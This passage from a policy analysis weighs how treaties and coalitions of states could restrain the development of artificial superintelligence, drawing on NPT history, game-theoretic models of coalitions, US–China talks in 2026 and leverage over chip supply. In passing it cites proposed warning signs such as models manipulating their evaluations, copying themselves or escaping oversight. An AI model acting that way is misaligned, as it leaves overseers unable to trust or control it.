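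France abstained in the General Assembly and declined to sign the NPT, though it said it would behave as if it had signed. The government in Beijing also rejected the treaty, but the government in Taiwan, which had ratified it in January 1970, still held China's seat on the Security Council. When Beijing took over the seat in October 1971, two of the five veto-holders were outside the NPT. Both joined in 1992.

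So even a treaty that the superpowers wrote for themselves took effect before all five veto-holders had joined. If it had required all five to join first, it might not have taken effect for another 22 years. By then West Germany and Japan, two of the states that people most expected to build a bomb, had been parties for well over a decade.

The NPT's main purpose was to prevent new nuclear powers. France and China already had the bomb, but starting the treaty without them left them free to help other countries get it. American officials concluded in the 1980s that China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme.

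The NPT now has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it might have been. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. Four new nuclear powers in half a century is a fairly good result for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but under the MIRI draft even one failure would be too many, because Scher and colleagues consider a single ASI as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war. The draft's measures against non-members therefore go much further than the NPT's.

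### US–China talks in late 2026

In 2026 the United States and China started talking about AI again, but neither has agreed to limit it. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Even without a treaty, the talks could be useful to the United States because, according to former American officials, they would offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

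Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Holding it alongside trade negotiations may have helped to get the dialogue started, but it also makes it easier for either side to trade commitments on AI safety for concessions on tariffs or chips.

Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to refer to AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks are about ASI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree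 to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

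Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement's scope is unclear because, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major military operations. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control.

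Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

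The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble the confidence-building measures at the start of MIRI's staged path. They are progress since the beginning of the year, when the two governments had no regular talks on AI. But they would not stop either country from training any model it likes, and Trump's statements suggest he does not intend them to lead to limits.

### Restraint without trust

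Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China could agree on limits to AI without trusting each other (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). Wagman says that neither country will hold back if it thinks the other is secretly continuing, and that they are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, escape oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

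Wagman proposes that the United States and China negotiate when to slow or pause AI development instead of how fast it should advance. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it.

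Since perfect verification is impossible, Wagman aims to make detection likely enough, and the penalty large enough, that complying is the better choice. Suppose a country gains G by cheating, its rival detects the cheating with probability p, and detection brings a penalty of L. Complying is then the better choice if p × L is greater than G. If the penalty is 40, a country that would gain 10 by cheating does better to comply when the chance of detection is above 25%, but a country that would gain 100 would not be deterred even if detection were certain.

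The gain could be that large if a government believed that ASI would give it a decisive advantage. This is a good reason to brake early, as Wagman suggests, while a secret project would still be far from success and its expected gain would be smaller. To brake early, the two countries would have to recognise the warning signs in time and agree on what they meant. A government whose companies were ahead would have a reason to dispute them.

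Other governments can try to bring the United States and China together. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a Manchester Compact on keeping humans in control of AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the research institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs American and Chinese support. The two countries belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact there. If either did, Britain could still take the text to a smaller group.

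### Two vetoes in place of five

Starting with the United States and China removes the need for French, British and Russian consent, but either of those two states can still prevent an agreement. Neither government is close to accepting the MIRI draft.

Both states would keep their vetoes after the agreement started. Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which cover sites where one member suspects another of cheating. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modeled the Council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, but that board has 35 members, and no single state can block its decisions. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own satellites and intelligence services to check on each other.

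A deadlock would also weaken the limits over time. If the research ban failed and training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall by two-thirds each year to hold capabilities steady. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the lower cap would lapse after 30 days if either the United States or China did not approve it.

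The bargain might also serve the two countries better than everyone else. Under the draft, a company in Brazil or France that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would have to show the technical body all its code and data. It would then need written approval from inspectors from the United States and China, where its largest competitors are based. The draft includes protections against copying, but other members would have no vote on whether a refusal was fair. In defense of the small Council, Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve changes.

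The history of the NPT suggests that some states would refuse such terms. India declined to sign partly because the treaty let only five states keep nuclear weapons. An AI agreement whose rules only two states could change would invite the same complaint. In the example above, the third country's refusal would shorten the time to ASI from 10 years to 5.5.

Pressure would work less well on some of these states. France, for example, has its own AI developer, Mistral, as well as nuclear weapons and a veto over any Security Council sanctions. The United States and China could restrict France's supply of chips, but only with the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those three could reasonably ask for a say in the rules before agreeing to enforce them.

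## How a small coalition grows, and what growth costs

A coalition that starts without the United States and China avoids their vetoes but lacks most of the world's AI computing power. It has to grow or find another way to influence the two countries. Researchers have modelled how international agreements grow, mostly with pollution and trade in mind, and they disagree about whether an agreement that admits more members must require less of each one.

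### When no state wants to leave or join

International agreements have no outside enforcer, so the economist Scott Barrett studied agreements that states keep out of self-interest (*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, 1994). Such an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Stable coalitions can be very small. Suppose that a state loses 10 units of benefit by restraining some dangerous activity, and that each state's restraint gives every state, including itself, 3 units. No state will act alone, because it would end up 7 units worse off. If k states act together, each nets 3k − 10, while every other state gets 3k without restraining the activity.

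| Members | Each member nets | A member that left would net |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 |
| 100 | 290 | 297 |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 1, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get nothing. A coalition of five is not stable, because if one member left, the other four would still net 2 each and would carry on. The state that left would then get 12 without contributing, instead of the 5 it netted as a member. A potential fifth member faces the same choice and stays out. The coalition therefore stays at four, even though each state would net 290 if a hundred took part.

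In this example, the stable size is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, rounded up. If each state's restraint were worth only 0.06 to every state, the stable coalition would have 167 members, but each would gain 0.02. The coalition is large only when its members have little to gain. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analyses a related model and finds that full cooperation can be unsustainable among three countries on some problems and sustainable among 200 on others.

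Restraint can also push an activity into other countries, which economists call leakage. If leakage cut the benefit of each state's restraint from 3 to 2, four members would no longer break even, and the coalition would need five. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) says that the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because of concern about leakage.

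### What it would take to bring in a leading AI state

A member that leaves a coalition of five or more saves 10 and loses the benefit of its own restraint, which is worth 3 to it, so it gains 7. If the coalition can impose a penalty of 7 on outsiders, a member no longer gains by leaving. The same penalty is enough whether the coalition has five members or a hundred.

A leading AI state would give up much more than an ordinary member. Suppose it would lose 40 in revenue and military advantage by restraining itself, and gain 3 from that restraint. The penalty would have to be 37, more than five times the penalty needed for an ordinary member. A coalition could therefore have enough leverage to keep all its other members and still be far from changing the leader's mind.

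Members could reduce the necessary penalty by making their own restraint depend on the leader's. If ten states promised to restrain themselves only if the leader joined, the leader would lose the 30 it gains from their restraint by refusing, and a penalty of 7 would be enough. But each of the ten would net 20 by going ahead without the leader, so the leader might not believe that they would carry out the threat.

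Europe has made conditional offers of this kind on climate change, without much success. Barrett recounts that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same. They refused, and Europe settled for a cut of 8%.

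The size of a penalty also depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.5 and costs the member nothing. Four members could impose a penalty of only 2, and no other state would join. Once the coalition had 14 members, the penalty would reach 7 and the remaining ordinary states would start to join. The leading AI state would not join until the coalition had 74 members.

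In this version, the hard part is growing from four members to 14. A coalition of ten would shrink back to four, because its penalty would be too small to keep members from leaving. An entry-into-force rule could help. If the treaty took effect only after any 15 states had ratified it, no state would have to restrain itself while the coalition was still too small.

### Admitting the most willing states first

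A coalition can also choose the order in which it admits members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an agreement becomes deeper if it starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others in order of their willingness. In the paper's model, members vote on one policy for everyone, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority.

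Suppose eleven states want different limits on an activity. The strictest state wants a limit of 1, the next wants 2, and so on up to 11. If all eleven begin together, and the limit is 11 unless they agree on something stricter, the strictest whole-number limit that two-thirds of them would support is 6.

Now suppose the first five states start alone and settle on 3. The sixth, seventh and eighth each prefer a looser limit but lack the votes to change it. When the ninth joins, six of the nine members prefer 4, so the limit moves to 4. It stays there after the last two join, because only seven of the eleven prefer 5. All eleven states end up with a limit of 4 instead of 6.

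Downs and his colleagues looked for this pattern in the European Union and in environmental agreements. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) summarises the evidence as suggesting that gradual admission explains the depth of the European Union and of some of the environmental institutions. The European case fits, since six states founded the European Community and others joined later. But founders this keen might have integrated deeply under any admissions policy, so the effect of gradual admission is hard to separate from the effect of their enthusiasm.

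The argument also depends on reluctant states eventually wanting to join. European countries that disliked some of the Community's rules still wanted access to its market. If an AI coalition admitted states in order of willingness, the United States would be among the last to join, judging by its statements at the Security Council. By then the rules would be hard to change, which would help preserve their depth but give the United States another reason to refuse.

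### Letting members take on different duties

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Michael Gilligan (2004) disputes the idea that reluctant members make an agreement shallower. He traces this idea to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If two states are willing to pollute very little and a third is not, letting the first two pollute more does nothing to win over the third, which wants a looser limit for itself.

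In Gilligan's example, five states bargain over how much each may pollute. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth, which is more reluctant, would emit 2. One of the four willing states proposes the treaty and gets much better terms for doing so.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
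| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state makes the treaty both broader and deeper. That state cuts its own emissions by a third, and three of the other members cut theirs further because they get something in return. Gilligan points out that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, invited a wide range of states, including protectionist ones such as India.

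However, the reluctant state in the example would be better off outside the treaty, where it could enjoy the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because, in the model, the treaty cannot start until every invited state accepts, so refusing just prolongs the negotiations. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. It matters a lot here because the coalition-first route gives up the requirement for everyone's consent, and if four states can go ahead alone, the fifth can wait and free-ride.

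In Stone and colleagues' model, a separate quota for each country could bring every state in. But they consider universal participation unrealistic, and they also argue that bargaining over quotas is inefficient. They note that even the Kyoto Protocol's varied targets came out of arguments about general rules, such as how much credit a country should get for its forests.

Tailored terms can also attract members by making an agreement less demanding. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would ratify. Barrett observes that this increased participation but reduced the protocol's overall effect. The UN climate convention of 1992, Kyoto's parent treaty, is a more extreme case. Nearly every state had joined it by 2008 and compliance was perfect, but it did not require any state to cut its emissions.

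Gilligan's argument applies well to many duties in an AI agreement. The Netherlands could control exports of chipmaking machines, South Korea could track memory chips, and a country with neither industry could report its data centres and admit inspectors. No member would have to do less just because another had a different job.

It applies less well to a cap on training. If the United States would accept a cap only at 10²⁷ operations, members could agree to that while keeping their own at 10²⁴. The higher cap might still slow American developers down. But if 10²⁶ operations turned out to be enough for ASI, strict caps elsewhere would not stop an American developer from building it. To keep every developer below a dangerous level, the cap has to be low enough in every country that could reach that level, so here a reluctant leading state could make the agreement shallower.

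### What happened when the trade system grew

Depth is hard to measure in most agreements, but for trade agreements economists can estimate how much more two countries trade when both are members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) makes this estimate for the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), using trade figures from 1948 to 2012.

Both organisations raised trade most when they had the fewest members. By the study's main estimate, GATT membership raised trade between two members by about 20% when the treaty had ten members. By the mid-1960s, when it had about 60, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO raised trade by nearly 50% in 1995, when it had 98 members, but its effect had also faded by 2005, when it had about 148.

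Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Any GATT member could block new rules, and a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. As membership grew, more governments could do this. The WTO made rulings much harder to block but kept consensus for new rules, and its members failed to complete the round of talks they began in 2001.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. With a different statistical method, the WTO's effect still declined, but the GATT appeared to have no effect at any size. Membership also grew in almost every year, so anything else that gradually weakened the two organisations would look like a result of growth. For example, governments were replacing tariffs with other trade barriers during the same period. Bearce and colleagues attribute part of this shift to the consensus rule too, but it could have happened in a smaller organisation.

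Bearce and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies, which compared agreements at their founding, found little sign of a trade-off between breadth and depth. This fits Gilligan's account of the GATT's creation. An agreement can apparently start out both broad and deep but become harder to deepen as it grows, especially if every new member gets a veto. For an AI coalition that plans to tighten its rules later, the voting rule may therefore matter more than the number of founders.

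### How the leading state's size affects membership

Stone and colleagues model an agreement in which a leading state decides how much effort to demand, and every member must make the same effort. A large country achieves more with that effort than a small one, so its own contribution makes more difference to its welfare. When the leader demands more, the smallest members therefore drop out first.

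A larger leader tends to demand more effort and accept a smaller coalition to get it. In one set of simulations with many small states, increasing the leader's size by about half raised the effort it demanded by 59% and reduced its coalition's share of the other states' combined size from 44% to 32%. In one of the paper's worked examples, however, the largest possible coalition also sustains the most effort.

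Large leaders also find it harder to make credible threats. Members punish a state that cheats by suspending cooperation for a while, but a large leader benefits so much from its own contribution that others doubt it would stop. In the earlier example with ten members, if one state cheats, the other nine can carry on and net 17 each, or stop for a year and net nothing. If stopping brings the cheating state back, each of the nine gains an extra 3 a year afterwards, so they need almost six years to make up the loss.

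In the model, the leader can get around this problem in two ways. It can reserve the benefits of cooperation for members, in which case every state joins, although keeping outsiders from benefiting may be expensive. Or it can build an institution that catches cheats faster. In the ten-member example, a state gets 27 a year while cheating and 20 a year if honest. If the others need three years to notice and then stop cooperating for one, the cheat collects 81 over the four years, against 80 for an honest member. If they notice within a year, the cheat collects 27 over two years, against 40 for an honest member. Stone and colleagues find that faster detection makes an agreement both broader and deeper.

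Applied to AI, the model would predict a narrow and demanding agreement if the United States led it, and a broader and shallower one if Britain or France did. Proposals in which middle powers adopt very strict rules from the start fit poorly with this prediction. But the model assumes equal effort, which does not fit a cap on training. A country with no large AI developers would give up almost nothing by accepting a cap. Small states would therefore be the easiest members to keep, and the United States and China would have the most reason to leave.

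### Where AI differs from pollution and trade

In most of these models, each extra member makes everyone a little safer or richer. That assumption is reasonable for accidents and misuse, and for work that members can share, such as testing AI models, but not for ASI if the weakest-link argument is right.

Free riding would also work differently. Suppose that only three states could build ASI, that each values preventing it at 50, and that each gives up 40 by holding back. If all three hold back, each gains 10 overall. A state that leaves loses the benefit along with the others, so it cannot free ride. The agreement is stable without any penalty, provided that each state trusts the others to hold back. But a government that values prevention at only 30 will refuse whatever the others do. Convincing it that the danger is real could do more than a penalty, since no penalty would be needed once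 it valued prevention at more than 40.

Another difference is that states have time to respond to violations of pollution and trade agreements. A country that exceeds its emissions cap this year does limited damage, and others can retaliate next year. A state that secretly built ASI might only need to succeed once, so the threat of later punishment would not deter it much. The other members also could not credibly threaten to resume their own ASI projects if they believed ASI would be a catastrophe for everyone.

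Time is also a problem for gradual admission. The European Community took 15 years to admit its first new members, and its founders lost little by waiting. While an AI coalition grew, the computation needed for a given level of capability would keep falling, so more states could build dangerous systems each year. If the coalition admitted states strictly in order of willingness, those whose restraint mattered most might still be outside when their developers reached ASI.

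## How members press and attract the states outside

A coalition could make staying outside less attractive to the United States and China instead of waiting for them to join. The middle-power ASI agreement is the fullest plan for doing this, and it assumes no help from either superpower at the start. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same drafters, argues that a middle power has little chance of winning a race to ASI and can do little by itself to stop one. It could ally with a superpower and hope that its ally wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". But even if the ally won and kept control of its ASI, the middle power would have no recourse against anything the ally did afterwards. The drafters concluded that middle powers would do better to act together.

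### The middle-power agreement, step by step

States would sign the agreement first, but it would take effect only once the signatories had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, governments could find out which others were willing to join without antagonising the superpowers or bearing the cost of penalties too weak to work.

Once the agreement was active, members would accept limits and inspections like those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, which would slow the non-members' developers. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members too, so those developers would lose customers.

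The agreement would also list red lines in AI research and set a penalty for each one an outside state crossed. As a state crossed more dangerous lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to use force in self-defence, although the legality of that clause is doubtful.

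If the members fixed the penalties in advance, outsiders would know what penalty each step would bring. The members could also all act at once, so a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to do so against the whole group. This matters because a large state can usually hurt a single small one with little harm to itself. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021, Lithuanian exports to China fell by about 90% within weeks. The European Union brought a World Trade Organization case against China over this in January 2022 but suspended it two years later.

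The drafters hope that the superpowers will eventually compete to join. Suppose each superpower would lose 5 units by staying outside a small coalition but 40 by joining alone, because its rival would carry on racing. Both stay out. Now suppose the coalition grows until each would lose 30 by staying outside. The larger coalition can also slow down whichever superpower remains outside, so one that joins alone loses only 20. Each superpower then does better to join, whatever its rival does. Once one joins, its market also closes to the other, which then loses much more by staying out.

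This reasoning is sound, but the strategy can work only if the coalition makes it harder to stay outside and easier to join at the same time, before either superpower thinks it is about to win.

### Who would reach the 20% threshold

The International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecasts put world GDP at $128 trillion. The United States and China produce more than 42% of it, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The table combines those forecasts with current population figures for the rich economies most likely to lead a coalition.

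| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Japan | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| South Korea | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **28.2%** | **8.9%** |

The group easily meets the GDP threshold but has less than half the population it needs, leaving it about 920 million people short.

India alone could close the gap, bringing the coalition to about 26% of the world's population and 31% of its GDP. Without India or the two superpowers, the coalition would need at least four more members. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would bring it to just over 20% of the world's population. To meet the population test, rich states must therefore offer something to large developing countries, which have had little say in AI so far and may care more about access to the technology than about limiting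 it.

The European Union's GDP is almost as hard to replace. The other four economies in the table together have only 10.4% of world GDP, and a coalition without the EU would need about half the GDP of the rest of the world outside the two superpowers. EU sanctions also need the consent of all 27 member governments, so any one of them could hold up the penalties.

Neither the GDP test nor the population test measures power over AI. Suppose the United Kingdom, Canada, India and every EU country except the Netherlands joined. Together they would have 25% of world GDP and 24% of world population, enough for the agreement to take effect, but it would not cover the maker of the most advanced lithography machines or the main makers of AI memory. A third condition based on chipmaking equipment would help, but it might give the Netherlands or Japan a veto.

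### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Restricting trade with outsiders worked very well for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol could take effect only after 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption, so its members made up most of the market from the start. When it took effect in January 1989, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it, and they accounted for about four-fifths of consumption.

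The parties had a year to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and in 1993 they stopped exporting the chemicals to non-parties. They also banned imports of refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. Non-parties that could show they were following the rules were exempt. The parties considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with solvents, but decided this was not feasible. An AI coalition would have the same difficulty with software or drug designs produced by a prohibited model, because customs officers could not tell them from software or designs produced in other ways.

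In 1990 the parties also created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, whose exporters had a lot to lose from the trade ban, also joined in 1992. The protocol now has 198 parties and has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

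The protocol succeeded partly because of favourable conditions that an AI coalition would not have. The United States, one of the largest producers, was among the treaty's strongest supporters. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the country would gain more than 100 times what it spent. Most of the market was therefore already inside the treaty when the parties started to press smaller producers and consumers. The middle powers would be pressing outsiders that hold most of the world's AI computing power.

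### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus used simulations to study how much trade pressure it takes to get states to join a "climate club". Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on every import from non-members. The simulations divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined if that served its own interests, and tested tariffs from zero to 10%.

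No stable club formed without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, fairly low tariffs still produced high participation. At $100, even a 10% tariff left participation well short of complete. A modest tariff can therefore be enough when members' obligations are modest, but more demanding obligations require a larger penalty.

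An agreement to prevent ASI would require a great deal from the states that join. In 2024 the United States sold about $950 billion of goods to the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which was about 3% of American GDP. If those five put a 10% tariff on all these goods, and American exporters absorbed the whole tariff without losing any sales, the cost would be about 0.3% of GDP. A government that expected AI to transform its economy and armed forces would give a loss of that size little weight.

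A full embargo would hurt the United States much more, but it would also hurt the coalition. The same five economies sold the United States nearly $1.4 trillion of goods in 2024, about 4% of their combined GDP. By this measure, a complete break in trade would cost them more than it would cost the Americans. Their best chance is to withhold things the United States cannot easily replace.

### Chips as leverage

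The hardest things to replace are in the chip supply chain. The table shows what the superpowers would lose at each bottleneck and how much the main suppliers depend on them, using 2024 sales figures.

| Bottleneck | Main suppliers | Loss to the United States | Loss to China | The suppliers' exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | New machines and servicing for its chip factories | Older machines and servicing | 36% of sales to China, 16% to the United States |
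| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most of its AI chips | Much less, because American controls already block most orders for AI chips | About 70% of sales to North America |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Most of its supply, though the American company Micron makes some | Fairly little, because American controls already restrict these sales | More than 60% of SK Hynix's sales to the United States |

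A coalition would have more leverage over the United States than over China. The Netherlands has never let China buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and American rules have cut China off from most of the best AI chips. A coalition would therefore have fewer new restrictions to threaten China with, although it could stop servicing the older machines that Chinese factories rely on. The United States would lose supplies it uses every day. American officials would probably see an embargo that treated both countries alike as helping China, and would be less willing to join as a result.

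Withholding chips and chipmaking machines from the United States would be the strongest pressure members could apply, but it is also the least likely to be available. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help if China attacks, so its government would take an enormous risk by cutting off chips to the United States. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and worries about North Korea. The Netherlands has somewhat more freedom, but ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. If Washington blocked their export, ASML could not build its most advanced machines for anyone.

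Chip embargoes also work slowly, because factories can keep using the machines they have for years, though with more breakdowns if ASML's engineers stay away. The middle-power agreement's drafters have written elsewhere that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' AI programmes, but that both would probably build domestic supply chains within several years. TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. A coalition that waited until 2030 to use its leverage might have lost much of it by then.

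The import limits on AI services would give members another kind of leverage. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, notes that conditions on access to the European market have changed how large American technology companies behave. But the members' own companies would lose the best models and so become less competitive with firms in countries that stayed out. The limits would also do little about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, since a company can run those on its own computers without importing a service.

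### American retaliation and Pax Silica

According to Brookings, Washington could respond even to a friendly attempt by middle powers to build up their own AI capacity with threats of licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or a weaker security relationship. Chip restrictions could affect Japan, for example, whose main project to develop AI for robots plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A coalition openly trying to stop American AI development would have to expect all of these measures at once.

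In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Other governments now know that a service their hospitals or ministries depend on could disappear overnight. This risk may persuade some to look for alternatives and others to avoid offending Washington.

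China could retaliate too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

Acting in unison would make it harder to single out one member for punishment, but a superpower could still offer each member a private deal. If twelve members each faced a loss of 10 from retaliation, the first to leave could avoid that loss and perhaps earn a reward, leaving the other eleven with less leverage. One of the agreement's drafters has acknowledged that the first version did not deal with this problem, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. MIRI's *Summary* describes a milder approach in the MIRI draft, which includes a process for orderly withdrawal. Heavy penalties would make a coalition harder to break up but would make cautious governments less likely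 to join. A fund that compensated the members hit hardest would reduce the temptation to leave without deterring those governments, though the richest members would have to pay for most of it.

Many of the states that a coalition needs have already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026) lists seven countries that signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an early analysis, also counts the Netherlands among the founding countries and lists Taiwan and Canada as guests.

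So at least four of the five economies in the threshold table belong to Pax Silica. Membership does not forbid them from regulating AI, but in June 35 countries signed a related American statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits signatories to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. A government that signed it and then accepted a cap on training would be reversing its position within a few years, and possibly within months.

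Washington may also be about to demand exclusivity from the 35 signatories of Pax Silica. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that, according to Brookings, would bar them from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. But the draft did not mention China, and its wording could easily cover a middle-power agreement on ASI. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

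Chip controls are much easier to use with the United States inside the group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that already restrict chip exports. These states could withhold the best chips from any country that tried to become a "compute haven" where developers could escape regulation. Pax Silica already brings together many of the suppliers the agreement would need. Withholding chips would probably work against most countries, but it would not restrain the United States itself.

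In July 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, wrote that the middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* Colby has an obvious interest in saying so, but France's disagreement with the rest of the EU over Pax Silica suggests that he is partly right, even about close neighbours.

### When a superpower thinks ASI is near

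The middle-power agreement's drafters accept that economic pressure will work only for a limited time. If the superpowers came to believe that ASI was within reach, they might put up with huge temporary costs for a chance of total victory. Even complete economic isolation might then fail, and the drafters say more extreme measures might be necessary.

In the two-superpower example, a superpower that joined alone lost 20 once the coalition was large. If its rival were a year away from ASI, it might lose 500, and no trade penalty could match that. A superpower that thought it was about to win would have just as little reason to stop.

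China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that economic pressure will not make a state give up an interest it considers existential, so those applying the pressure have to ask for something the state can concede. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, states with more than half of the world's GDP imposed sanctions on it, but Russia kept fighting. The middle-power agreement would take effect with members that hold as little as 20% of world GDP.

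One of the drafters has replied that harsh economic measures could at least slow the superpowers down and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. That is possible, but it turns a plan for trade pressure into one for confrontation between nuclear powers. The argument better supports starting early, when the coalition could ask for less. For example, a request to report large training runs would threaten neither superpower's position, and a modest penalty might be enough to get them to comply.

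Starting early is also difficult, because governments will probably accept the costs of an embargo only when they are convinced that ASI is a serious danger, and whatever convinces them may also convince the superpowers that ASI is close. The coalition would need its members to take ASI seriously some time before Washington and Beijing began to treat it as a prize within reach.

### What a coalition could offer

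Inducements avoid some of these problems, since a state has little reason to retaliate against an offer. The obvious inducement is access to frontier AI models, but a coalition of middle powers has none to share and would have to build its own. Reed, who interviewed the policy researcher Anton Leicht in June 2026, reports Leicht's estimate that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, compared with the more than $700 billion that five American companies together expect to spend in 2026. Leicht thinks it probably will not happen, because governments would be borrowing for a speculative project that the United States could disrupt. If the coalition opposes ASI, its own cap on training might also prohibit the model.

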